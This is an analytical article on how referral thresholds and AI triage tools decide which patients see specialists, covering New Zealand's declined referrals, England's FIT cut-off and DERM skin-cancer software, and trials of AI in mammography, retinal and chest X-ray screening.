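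The defence is strongest within a single hospital, where the same tool and cut-off apply to everyone, and much weaker as a claim about fairness across a country.

### Counting the patients below the line

Nobody knows how many patients New Zealand's hospitals turn away. 1News obtained figures only for the South Island, where hospitals declined 36,814 patients in 2022–23, 39,498 in 2023–24 and 37,662 in 2024–25 (*Health NZ data gap in true scale of declined specialist appointments*). Health New Zealand, which runs the public hospitals, said that departments could see their own declined referrals but that its computer systems could not easily produce a national total.

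Patients were most often declined because they did not meet the threshold for an appointment. According to *Quantifying and understanding the impact of unmet need* (Gauld, Bateman and Bowden, 2024), "below threshold" officially means that the referral is appropriate and the patient would benefit, but the case falls below the hospital's capacity threshold, which may be clinical, financial or both. Patients who don't need the specialist go into a separate category. A "below threshold" label is therefore close to an admission of wrongful exclusion, although "would benefit" is a weaker standard than "needed".

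Even the South Island total is uncertain. Scoop's *Hidden Waiting List Exposed; Unmet Health Need Unreported*, an opinion column relaying an investigation by The Post, puts declined referrals in the island's five districts at 66,575 in 2025, 77% above the 1News figure for 2024–25. A six-month difference in the reporting period could hardly explain that gap, so the two counts probably include different kinds of referral.

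The Association of Salaried Medical Specialists, the senior doctors' union, collected figures from seven districts with about 44% of New Zealand's population. *Unmet, unmeasured and unseen* (2026) estimates that hospitals there declined 112,348 referrals in 2025, or 20%, up from 18.4% in 2023. The data are provisional, and the 2025 Auckland figure is extrapolated from six months. The union scales its estimate up to more than 255,000 declined referrals nationally and notes that this exceeds the 198,812 people on the official waiting list. But that compares a full year's refusals with a waiting list at one moment, and a patient declined three times is counted three times. The union's stronger evidence is an internal Health New Zealand policy under which a service's capacity constraints "are factored into the clinical acceptance criteria".

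Gauld and colleagues at the University of Otago made the most thorough attempt to measure the trend in declined referrals, working for a body that represents general practice. They took New Zealand's national records of first referrals to public hospital specialists from 2018 to 2022, about 600,000 a year, and modelled the chance that a clinician declined each one. After adjusting for the patient's sex, age, ethnicity, neighbourhood deprivation and district, they found that the risk of being declined rose by 5.2% a year in relative terms. Clinicians declined 11.4% of referrals in 2018 and 14.2% in 2022. In the peer-reviewed version, *Quantifying unmet secondary healthcare need in New Zealand* (2025), the annual rise is 4.1%.

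The 95% confidence interval around the original figure is narrow, from 5.0% to 5.5%, because there were so many referrals, but it doesn't account for errors in the records. In the Southern district, the recorded share of referrals declined rose from 7.6% to 54.4% over the period, while the number of recorded referrals fell from 33,293 to 4,427. Counties Manukau, which serves part of Auckland, apparently declined only 0.2% of its patients in 2022. These are almost certainly faults in reporting. In Canterbury and Nelson Marlborough, the share declined also jumped in 2020, when recorded referrals rose sharply. Without these two districts and Southern, the national share declined still rises, but only from about 11.9% to 13.1%. This is a cautious estimate, because leaving out districts with steep increases is bound to shrink the trend.

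The model also did not account for how ill the patients were. If GPs had begun to refer milder cases, hospitals could have declined more referrals without changing the threshold. But GPs' own accounts suggest that they hold back milder cases. Luke Bradford of the Royal New Zealand College of General Practitioners told 1News that thresholds rise as services get busier, and that GPs learn the threshold and often stop referring patients who fall below it. One GP told Gauld's team that a referral takes five to ten minutes of mostly unpaid work and is pointless if the hospital will refuse it. When GPs stop making such referrals, the share declined can fall while more patients go without a specialist.

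It can also be hard to tell whether the cut-off was to blame in a particular case. Tracey Rollinson, an Auckland woman with severe pain and trouble walking, told 1News that the public hospital declined her an appointment with a neurologist. A private neurologist found that she had colon cancer, which had affected her nerves. Health New Zealand explained that she already had a follow-up arranged with a private neurologist.

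### A cut-off that stays put

England's urgent pathway for suspected bowel cancer uses the same cut-off everywhere, however many patients are waiting. A patient with symptoms such as a lasting change in bowel habit sends a stool sample to a laboratory, which measures the blood in it with a faecal immunochemical test (FIT). NICE's 2023 guidance sets the cut-off at 10 micrograms of haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, per gram of stool. GPs urgently refer patients at or above that level. If more patients reach it than hospitals can examine, they wait longer for a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel).

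The cut-off misses some cancers. D'Souza and colleagues tested it in a 2021 study of 9,822 patients in England who were already on the urgent pathway. All of them had a colonoscopy whatever their FIT result, so the researchers could count the missed cancers. At a cut-off of 10, the test detected about 91% of the 329 cancers and missed about 30. Nearly 8,000 patients were below the cut-off, and roughly 1 in 265 of them had cancer.

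A cut-off of 2 would have caught 97% of the cancers, about 20 more than a cut-off of 10, but it would have put some 1,800 more patients above the cut-off, which is around 89 extra colonoscopies for each extra cancer. By the formula at the start of this section, keeping the cut-off at 10 makes sense only if missing a bowel cancer is less than about 88 times as bad as an unneeded colonoscopy. A skin clinic might choose a higher ratio, because looking at a mole is harmless, while a colonoscopy is unpleasant and occasionally injures the bowel.

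Capacity can still influence a fixed cut-off when a committee first chooses it. England's bowel screening programme posts the same test to people without symptoms. When it adopted the test in 2019, it set the cut-off at 120, largely because hospitals could not have provided the colonoscopies that a lower cut-off would have required.

NICE tells GPs to have safety-netting in place for patients with symptoms whose result is below 10, so that they know which changes to watch for and how to come back. GPs can also override the result. NICE tells them not to delay a referral if unexplained symptoms persist and the GP has a strong concern about cancer, for example because they can feel a mass in the abdomen. In New Zealand, the hospital decides, and a GP who disagrees may have to refer the patient repeatedly. Scoop's column describes a patient of Bryan Betty, a GP in Porirua, who had two years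 of worsening symptoms before getting an ear, nose and throat appointment on the fourth referral, which is the only one that will appear in the published waiting-list figures.

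## Discharging suspected skin cancer referrals without a clinician

At some English hospitals, the DERM software now discharges patients with suspected skin cancer, and no clinician checks its decision. By contrast, surgeons in New Zealand can override a patient's points, and English GPs can override a negative stool test. DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics, assesses photographs of a lesion (any abnormal patch or growth on the skin).

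### From referral to result

The GP makes an urgent referral as before, but the patient then goes to a photography appointment instead of seeing a dermatologist. At Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London, medical photographers take the pictures with an iPhone and the DERM app, according to the BBC's *AI used for skin cancer checks at London hospital*. Elsewhere, a nurse or healthcare assistant may take them. A dermoscopic lens attached to the phone magnifies the lesion and shows structures just below the skin's surface.

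Staff must first get the patient's informed consent and check that DERM can assess the lesion. The software is only for adults and is unsuitable for lesions on mucous membranes (such as the lining of the mouth), on the palms or soles, under or around a nail, or beneath hair. NICE says that people with several suspicious lesions or a history of skin cancer still go directly to a face-to-face appointment.

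Two checks then test whether the photograph is a dermoscopic image and whether its quality is good enough. In a study of a version called DERM+, 82 of 1,074 lesions (about 8%) had images that failed the suitability checks, according to HealthDay's *AAD* (2026).

DERM then labels the lesion as one of the three main skin cancers (melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma or basal cell carcinoma), one of two conditions that can turn into cancer, an atypical mole, or benign. The benign label covers ordinary moles, age spots, seborrhoeic keratoses (waxy growths) and a few other harmless lesions. If a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM assigns the most serious label, so a growth that looks partly like a seborrhoeic keratosis and partly like a melanoma is labelled "melanoma". With this rule, the developers chose to catch more cancers and accept more unneeded reviews, the same trade-off a committee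 makes when it lowers a cut-off.

A patient whose lesion is labelled benign gets the result and safety-netting advice. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely and may still discharge the patient.

### The quarter of lesions it cannot assess

Skin Analytics' data from NHS services suggest that DERM cannot assess about a quarter of lesions. Studies excluded 15.6% to 27.4% of lesions because of where they were or what covered them. These exclusions are cautious because the patients go to a dermatologist or teledermatologist instead. The restriction on palms and soles matters particularly for people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, who are more likely to have lesions there. NICE notes that lesions in these areas carry a higher risk of cancer.

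Ineligibility also limits how many referrals the software can discharge. If a quarter of the 10,000 referrals in the earlier example were ineligible, DERM would assess 7,500, of which 450 would be cancer if cancer were equally common among eligible and ineligible referrals. At a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 42%, it would clear about 2,980 people, including 22 or 23 with cancer. That is 30% of all referrals, and NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* gives the same figure for the share DERM is expected to discharge.

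### How often DERM misses a cancer

Most of the data come from Skin Analytics' monitoring of NHS services between April 2020 and November 2023. DERM flagged 97% of cancers and 95% of melanomas. The monitoring covered 85,955 lesions in 72,390 people, but NICE found that only 27,747 of the lesions, about a third, were usable for calculating sensitivity. These had a final outcome and had been assessed by a hospital service using a recent version of DERM.

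The missing outcomes could make the software seem more accurate than it is. If DERM clears a patient who has cancer, and nobody examines that patient again, the miss is never recorded. The company charges £30 per assessment, plus £8.20 if NHS staff review the case, and reduces the £38.20 total to £35.90 for hospitals that share their biopsy results. The discount encourages hospitals to report outcomes, but mainly for patients whom DERM flagged, since most biopsies come from them.

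Two studies compared DERM with clinicians on the same task. The table gives their results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | DERM-003 (2023) | DERM-005 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in the comparison | Face-to-face dermatologists | Teledermatologists |
| DERM's sensitivity | 96.0% (92.6–98.0) | 94.0% (84.7–98.1) |
| Clinicians' sensitivity | 93.8% (90.0–96.3) | 97.0% (88.7–99.5) |
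| DERM's specificity | 45.0% (39.5–50.6) | 73.3% (69.9–76.4) |
| Clinicians' specificity | 77.4% (72.4–81.8) | 71.9% (68.4–75.1) |

DERM detected slightly more cancers than the clinicians in one study and slightly fewer in the other. The sensitivities and intervals in DERM-005 correspond to 67 cancers, of which DERM missed four and the teledermatologists missed two. This difference is weak evidence about which is safer.

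NICE's committee noted that the confidence intervals overlapped and concluded that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists. This does not establish that the two are equally sensitive, because small studies tend to produce overlapping intervals whether or not the tests are equally good. To show that two tests are equivalent, researchers decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, then recruit enough patients to rule out anything larger. NICE acknowledged that neither study did this.

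The committee was also concerned about how DERM-003 determined the correct diagnosis. When a lesion had no biopsy, the study treated a single dermatologist's diagnosis as correct. If that dermatologist mistook a cancer for a harmless mole, the study would have recorded a correct warning from DERM as a false alarm.

The two studies differ most in specificity, which determines how many people DERM can send home. Among the 9,400 referrals without cancer in the earlier example, a specificity of 45.0% would leave 5,170 people for a dermatologist to review, compared with 2,510 at 73.3%. Thomas and colleagues (2023) found specificities of 70.1% to 73.4% at two NHS trusts, close to the higher figure. The mix of lesions probably explains part of the variation. In the DERM+ study, where clinicians had already chosen every patient's lesion for biopsy, the software cleared only 24.4% of those that proved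 harmless. The software is likely to flag the same lesions that worry a dermatologist.

That study is a firmer test of sensitivity because a laboratory examined every lesion. DERM+ detected all 102 squamous cell carcinomas and 99.2% of basal cell carcinomas, but 93.7% of melanomas, missing 8 of 126. Sensitivity was also lower for melanoma than for cancer overall in the NHS monitoring data. A delay is more dangerous for melanoma than for the other two cancers. Helen Marsden of Skin Analytics led the DERM+ study and was the first author of both studies in the table, so much of the central evidence has yet to come from independent researchers.

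There is far less evidence for people with black or brown skin. None of the participants in DERM-003 had black skin, and only 1% did in DERM-005. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for fewer than 1 in 200 of the UK's skin cancer diagnoses, so even large studies include few cases from these groups. Skin Analytics has more recent data in which DERM missed no cancers in patients with brown or black skin, but NICE considered the numbers small. A test with a true sensitivity of 74% would still have a 5% chance of detecting all of ten cancers.

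### NICE's conditions, and what changed in 2026

NICE's committee initially recommended more research. In May 2025 it instead allowed hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company collects evidence. NICE will then decide whether to recommend DERM for routine use. It can withdraw its approval if the company does not provide the evidence.

During this period, a healthcare professional should review the images of every patient with black or brown skin, and DERM's accuracy should be monitored regularly. For other patients, clinician review is an additional safeguard to use "when necessary". NHS England recommends that a hospital consider starting with a second read for every patient and move to autonomous use once it has confidence in the process.

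The British Association of Dermatologists wanted a stricter rule that would prevent autonomous discharge. In a statement quoted in The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*, it recommended that all patients have some input from a dermatologist until there is more evidence.

Skin Analytics takes a looser view of the conditions. Its *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* tells hospitals that NICE's measures to reduce risk are "guidance only", which hospitals can consider locally. It adds that the company is responsible for generating evidence, so individual hospitals need not take part unless they agree to. Hospitals do have some discretion, but NICE also states that they are responsible for implementing its guidance in their local context. A hospital that skipped the second read for a patient with brown skin would depart from the only safeguard NICE set for a specific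 group.

NICE last reviewed the guidance, now numbered HTG746 instead of HTE24, on 17 March 2026. It left the recommendations unchanged but revised the evidence the company must provide. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* originally listed a comparison of DERM's accuracy with teledermatology as essential for a future decision. Since March 2026, that comparison has counted only as supporting evidence. The essential evidence covers DERM's effect on workload and the rest of the pathway, and its accuracy in people with black or brown skin.

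NICE rates the existing comparison with teledermatology as "good indirect evidence", which may explain the change. It still expects evidence of DERM's own accuracy. But the committee could now recommend DERM for routine use without a new direct comparison of how many cancers the software and teledermatologists miss, which matters most to the patients DERM discharges. In the revised plan, NICE does ask for separate data on autonomous use and on use with a clinician's review. It also suggests the national cancer registry as a source of outcomes, which could reveal cancers in discharged patients who never returned to the same hospital.

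### Results from two hospitals

At a European dermatology conference in Vienna in autumn 2026, Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London presented results from two hospital sites. HealthDay (2026) reports that 8,391 patients went through the autonomous pathway and that 86% consented to let the software decide. The research appears to come from Chelsea and Westminster Hospital's trust, since Skin Analytics' *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (2026) attributes the study's main result to that trust.

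DERM's autonomous discharge rate was 37% at the first site and 32% at the second before exclusions, but the actual rates after exclusions were 31% and 25%. Patients refusing an autonomous decision may account for much of the gap. If 14% of those with a benign label had refused, the rates would have fallen to about 32% and 28%. Teledermatologists discharged another 24% and 25% of patients, so about half the patients at each site left the pathway without a face-to-face appointment.

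On this pathway, 26% to 29% of patients had biopsies, compared with 43% for conventional face-to-face care. Most or all of that reduction could come from having dermatologists look at good photographs first, rather than from the software. Skin Analytics' *Autonomous AI in action* (2025), which models results from pilot data at the same trust, also gives a biopsy rate of 43% for face-to-face care, but 27% for teledermatology with no AI.

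The estimate of clinicians' time saved has the same problem. The researchers calculated a saving of 2,851 hours compared with face-to-face care, or about 20 minutes for each of the 8,391 patients, which they equated to a 62% gain in capacity. In its 2025 figures, the company allows 20 minutes for a face-to-face case and 10 for a teledermatology case, so a hospital that already uses teledermatology would save much less time. NICE judged that DERM could be cost-effective compared with face-to-face assessment but was less certain about the comparison with teledermatology, partly because estimates of teledermatology's specificity range from 35% to 84.3%.

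DERM missed some cancers, but false negatives were rare. The researchers identified no resulting adverse outcomes "within available follow-up", a finding that depends on how long they followed patients and how they looked for harm. Someone with a missed melanoma may not notice a change for months, and may then go to a different hospital.

The first patients DERM discharged on its own could have had only about two years of follow-up by the time of the conference, and most patients must have had less. During the trust's pilot, a dermatologist employed by the company checked every patient DERM cleared, and in September 2024 a case study by Skin Analytics (2024) still described removing that check as a future step.

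The actual discharge rates imply that the software sent away roughly 2,100 to 2,600 people. Skin Analytics claims that DERM is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out cancer, and at that rate 10 to 13 of them would have had cancer. Many of these cancers would probably be basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread, so one would expect no reported harm for a year or two even if DERM had missed them. The results make a large and immediate safety failure unlikely, but they cannot exclude a small rate of serious harm. Even with complete follow-up, seeing no cases of serious harm among that many people would be compatible with a rate of about 1 in 800.

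A grant from La Roche-Posay, a skincare brand owned by L'Oréal, partly supported the study. Thomas also sits on Skin Analytics' clinical advisory board. These connections are a reason to want a full paper, with the length of follow-up and the number of missed cancers, before treating the pathway as proven, though they don't make the results wrong.

### Cleared of cancer but not diagnosed

The dermatologists who advised NICE raised a different objection, which would apply even if DERM never missed a cancer. Many people on the urgent pathway have a non-cancerous skin disease that needs treatment. A dermatologist who sees an inflamed patch can rule out cancer, recognise the disease and recommend a treatment in one appointment. DERM recognises only six types of benign lesion and two types of pre-cancer.

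A GP might urgently refer a woman with a scaly patch on her leg, fearing cancer, when the patch is psoriasis. If DERM correctly finds no cancer, she leaves the urgent pathway without a diagnosis. She may have to return to her GP and join the routine dermatology queue, where waits are far longer. A study of cancer detection would count her case as a success for the software, even if she needed a dermatologist and was therefore wrongly excluded.

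The objection also weakens the argument that DERM saves time. If many discharged patients come back through the routine queue, DERM has moved the work to another clinic, and patients with inflammatory diseases, whom it was supposed to help, must compete with more people for appointments. NICE's committee accepted that this was uncertain and asked for evidence on both urgent and routine services.

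At the two hospitals, routine follow-up fell to 12% on the autonomous pathway, compared with 27% under standard teledermatology, which may mean that most discharged patients needed nothing more. But a patient who returns to her GP and is referred again six months later may not appear in the hospital's follow-up figures for the original referral. To find out, researchers would need to count new GP appointments and referrals among patients DERM discharged.

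Discharging patients without a clinician can give them an answer sooner. NHS England reports that 120,000 of the 650,000 people on the urgent skin cancer pathway in 2023–24 did not get a diagnosis or an all-clear within 28 days. According to Chelsea and Westminster Hospital's *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology*, patients with benign results often get reassurance the same day. Patients interviewed for an evaluation of DERM were very satisfied, especially with the speed, although many people offered the software would have liked a face-to-face appointment as well. The lay members of NICE's committee feared that patients cleared by AI alone might not trust the result and would go back to their GPs.

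### The maker's claims and the smartphone version

Skin Analytics (2026) announced in October that DERM would go live in all 18 NHS trusts in South East England, extending it to another 9 million people. The company describes this as the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history. The rollout has only just begun, but the company projects from its modelling that hospitals could discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first outpatient appointment. That would free 13,500 consultant hours a year, or about 27,000 appointments.

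The company also claims that DERM "correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". If this is a negative predictive value, as it appears to be, 1 in 200 of the patients it clears would have cancer. If each of the 27,000 appointments represented one discharged patient, about 135 people a year in the region would leave the urgent pathway with a cancer. Discharging the same number of urgent referrals at random would miss about 1,620, so the software would be much better than chance, but 135 missed patients a year are still enough to justify a system for finding them.

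Some of the publicity overstates the evidence. Skin Analytics describes DERM as "independently proven" to perform at least as well as a face-to-face dermatologist. In NICE's guidance, that comparison comes from DERM-003, which had a company employee as its first author and did not test for equivalence. DERM's specificity in the study was 32 percentage points lower than the dermatologists'.

In June 2026 Skin Analytics launched DERM Zero, which works on an ordinary smartphone without a dermoscopic lens. The user takes one photograph of the mole's location and one close-up, and within seconds the app recommends either a referral or no further action. The company says healthcare providers can offer it in GP surgeries, pharmacies and other community settings (Skin Analytics, 2026). Like DERM, it has a Class III CE mark, the European certification for the highest-risk medical devices. The mark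 allows the product to be sold for its stated purpose, but does not show how it will perform in a particular health service's patients.

The launch announcement for DERM Zero relies largely on DERM's record, including Skin Analytics' claim that monitoring shows DERM finds 98% of cancers. Those results came mainly from lesions that a GP had already judged suspicious and that trained staff photographed with a dermoscopic lens. A close-up without the lens contains less information, and the people who use a pharmacy service will have a different mix of lesions. DERM Zero therefore needs its own accuracy studies in the places where people will use it.

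NICE assessed DERM only for patients whom a GP had already referred, so its approval does not cover its use in pharmacies. A patient whom DERM wrongly clears at a hospital has a GP who was worried enough to refer them and can do so again, but someone wrongly cleared in a pharmacy may never have spoken to a doctor about the mole.

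## Breast, eye and chest images that get fewer readers or none

On DERM's autonomous pathway, no specialist looks at a lesion labelled benign. In most European breast screening programmes, by contrast, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), so a low score can remove one and still leave the other. Often only one specialist reads an eye photograph or a chest X-ray, so a low score can leave the image with no specialist reader.

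A second radiologist reading the same mammograms finds few extra cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for about every 2,300 additional readings. Breast radiology is short of staff, and the argument for triage is that a score could identify which mammograms are worth reading twice.

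### One radiologist instead of two

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups after their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Each score was meant to cover about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% scored 10. When the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the images as usual.

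The software also helped the radiologists who remained. They knew each woman's score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks showing suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of that group.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported cancer detection and workload for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the main outcome, interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a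 woman's last scheduled screening.

| | Software and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

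Radiologists in the software group did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

MASAI tested the scores, the marks and the removal of the second reader together, so it can't show that removing the second reader is harmless in itself. The marks and scores may have more than made up for the lost reading. The trial did not test what would happen if a hospital used the scores to cut readings but gave its radiologists no marks.

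MASAI also used one brand of mammography machine and one version of the software, and sixteen mostly experienced radiologists at a single unit read all the images. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which software instead replaced one of the two radiologists for every woman. Detection was about 4% higher than with two radiologists, which met the study's test for being no worse. The review calculates an average across three such studies but advises against using it, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

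### Why interval cancers are the outcome to count

A higher detection rate doesn't show how many women a programme wrongly cleared. Cleared patients have no further tests, as on DERM's pathway, so a missed cancer is recorded only if it causes symptoms or a later screening finds it.

Interval cancers provide that missing count. Doctors diagnose them regardless of the software's score, and a cancer registry records them, so nobody has to recheck the cleared images to count them. They are also the cancers most worth catching, because they tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening.

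Interval cancers are an imperfect count of mistakes, because some were not visible at the previous screening or did not yet exist. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists review the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and sort them into true negatives, minimal signs and false negatives. Across several studies of this kind, about 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the earlier images. If that held in MASAI, 16 to 25 of the 82 interval cancers in the software group would have been clear misses. The count also leaves out overlooked cancers that grow slowly and cause no symptoms before the next screening round.

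This matters less in a randomised trial, because new and invisible cancers should be about equally common in both groups. The MASAI researchers decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with the software, a kind of limit the DERM studies lacked. They observed 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the result narrowly met the limit. An 18% increase would mean about three extra interval cancers for every 10,000 women screened.

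Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "Fewer missed cancer cases". The trial did have 11 fewer with the software, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41). A safer conclusion is that using the software to halve the number of readings for most women did not cause a large increase in missed cancers.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected plus interval, that were found at screening. That total was 420 in the software group and 355 in the control group, although random allocation should have made the groups almost equally likely to have cancer. Chance may explain some of the 65 extra cancers. Others were probably cancers that a later screening would have found, and a few may never have caused the woman any trouble. Finding cancers of the last two kinds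 raises measured sensitivity without preventing any interval cancers.

Interval cancers can also reveal a weakness in the score that other measures miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of MASAI's software on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. But it gave the top score to only 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. With both versions, more than half of the interval cancers fell in the bands where MASAI assigned one reader.

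### A tag and a warning in Germany

PRAIM, a study at 12 German screening sites, is more than four times the size of MASAI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed mammograms from 461,818 women, read by 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every examination, so the software did not reduce the number of readers, but it changed how much attention they gave each examination.

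The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It also provided a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these images without help, and if she judged them normal, a warning marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. The warning appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, and 204 of the women had cancer.

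Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor a warning. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with the software.

That adjustment is the main reason to trust PRAIM less than MASAI. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the Vara viewer or the hospital's usual one, rather than being assigned one at random, and they could already see the normal tag in the worklist. Some read the tagged examinations quickly in the Vara viewer, then switched to the other viewer for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom and made it easier to discuss difficult cases with colleagues. The comparison group therefore received more of the worrying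 images and more of the cancers.

The researchers had not expected this and had to replace their planned analysis. They estimated the chance that each examination would be read with the software, given the radiologists involved and the software's tag, and gave most weight to examinations that could plausibly have been read with or without it. Before this correction, the detection rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. The correction is reasonable, and the result held in several checks, including one with a sham intervention. But most of the reported benefit depends on a statistical model of radiologists' habits. Vara staff also co-wrote the paper. Eisemann and colleagues had no results on interval cancers, which they expected would require two to three years of follow-up.

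### Eye photographs that no ophthalmologist reads

In the second design, no one reads the images that score low. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) examined this design in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*. They used 6,904 photographs from a hospital in Seoul, each showing the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The software looked for three conditions: diabetic retinopathy (damage from diabetes), age-related macular degeneration (a loss of central vision) and retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein). Images it cleared counted as negative, and an ophthalmologist decided the rest.

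This was a simulation. Three retina specialists had already read every image without the software, so the researchers changed each specialist's answer to negative wherever the software had cleared the image. They judged each specialist against the other two and left out images on which those two disagreed.

| | Sensitivity, specialist reads all | Sensitivity, software clears some | Images still read |
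|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 91.7% | 88.4% | 7.3–8.0% |
| Macular degeneration | 85.7% | 84.5% | 13.5–16.8% |
| Vein occlusion | 98.1% | 98.1% | 11.7–11.9% |

For diabetic retinopathy, the drop of 3.3 percentage points amounts to 15 more missed images per specialist, out of roughly 450 with the disease. For macular degeneration, each specialist's total rose by 8 missed images. The software missed none of the vein occlusions that the specialists had recognised.

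In a simulation like this, the software can lower sensitivity but not raise it, because a patient with the disease gets a correct result only if the software flags the image and the specialist then recognises the disease. MASAI's software could help radiologists find more cases because it also pointed them to suspicious areas. In a real eye clinic, a specialist might look harder at a flagged image or trust the flag too much, and the simulation could not measure either effect.

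The makers had chosen the software's cut-offs on separate data, aiming to flag 99% of images with each disease. In the Seoul photographs, it must have cleared at least 3.3% of those with diabetic retinopathy, since specialists had recognised the disease in that many of the images it cleared. That is more than three times the intended miss rate of 1%. A cut-off that is safe in one set of patients may not be safe in another, and without a second read, a clinic would have no early sign of the difference.

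Park and colleagues then tried a more cautious cut-off, aimed at 99.5%. For diabetic retinopathy, the loss shrank from about 3 percentage points to about 1, while the share of images needing a specialist rose only from 7–8% to 8–9%, which seems worthwhile. For macular degeneration, the same change raised the share from 14–17% to 18–22% and recovered very little of the loss. Results for vein occlusion did not change. A clinic would therefore do better to set a separate cut-off for each disease than to apply one safety margin to all of them.

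A clinic would probably check each image for all three diseases at once and send it to a specialist if any check was positive. Specialists would then read 28–30% of images, and average sensitivity would fall from 91.2% to 90.4%. Some images that one check missed would still reach a specialist because another was positive.

### Diseases the software has no label for

The researchers reviewed 12 images that this combined check had wrongly cleared. Three that the specialists had labelled as macular degeneration showed patches of damage from severe short-sightedness. The specialists' form had no box for "other abnormality", so they had probably ticked the nearest disease. The software had no label for this damage either. It correctly found none of its three diseases, but the retinas were still damaged and no ophthalmologist would have seen the images.

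A specialist who reads an eye photograph for signs of diabetes can also notice other diseases, such as glaucoma, which can cause blindness. The software in the study does not look for glaucoma. An image that shows glaucoma but none of the three target diseases could therefore leave the queue as a correct negative, just as a patient with psoriasis can leave DERM's pathway correctly cleared of cancer.

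Park and colleagues attribute most of the apparent loss of sensitivity to this mismatch between human labels and the software's targets, but their own list only partly supports this. Most of the other nine images showed diseases the software was supposed to find. Several cases were advanced, including one with severe scarring from macular degeneration and one with diabetic retinopathy. Another eye had scars from earlier laser treatment. Advanced or treated disease can look atypical, and sending these patients away would be among the software's worst errors.

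The study probably makes the design look safer than it would be in routine use. For macular degeneration, it left out the 6% to 12% of images on which the two reference specialists disagreed, and these are likely to include the hardest ones. At least one author was also affiliated with VUNO, the software's maker.

### Chest X-rays reported as normal

Chest X-rays are harder because software has to rule out pneumonia, a collapsed lung, a tumour, an enlarged heart and many other conditions before it can report one as normal. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a European CE mark for ChestLink, which issues final reports without a radiologist for X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence.

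Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink in 2023 on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, with three chest radiologists deciding what each image showed. ChestLink cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, which was 28% of the normal ones and 7.8% of the total. It also cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, including one of the 617 with a critical finding. Its sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was therefore 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the hospitals' original radiology reports.

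Those reports came from busy radiologists who may have seen some minor findings but not thought them worth reporting, so the gap overstates the software's advantage. The negative predictive value is also less impressive than the sensitivity. Of the 130 X-rays that ChestLink cleared, 10 were abnormal, or 1 in 13, compared with 1 in 133 in the skin cancer example. The rate is higher mainly because 72% of the chest X-rays were abnormal, although many of the abnormalities would not have changed the patient's care.

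A second Danish study by the same group, in 2024, suggests that more X-rays could qualify if "normal" also included findings of no clinical importance. At a sensitivity of 99.0%, the software could clear 344 of 1,961 X-rays, or 17.5%. When the researchers adjusted the software to miss the same share of notable findings as the radiologists' reports, it missed 27 critical findings and the reports missed 14. Software with the same sensitivity as radiologists can therefore do more harm, because its misses may be more serious.

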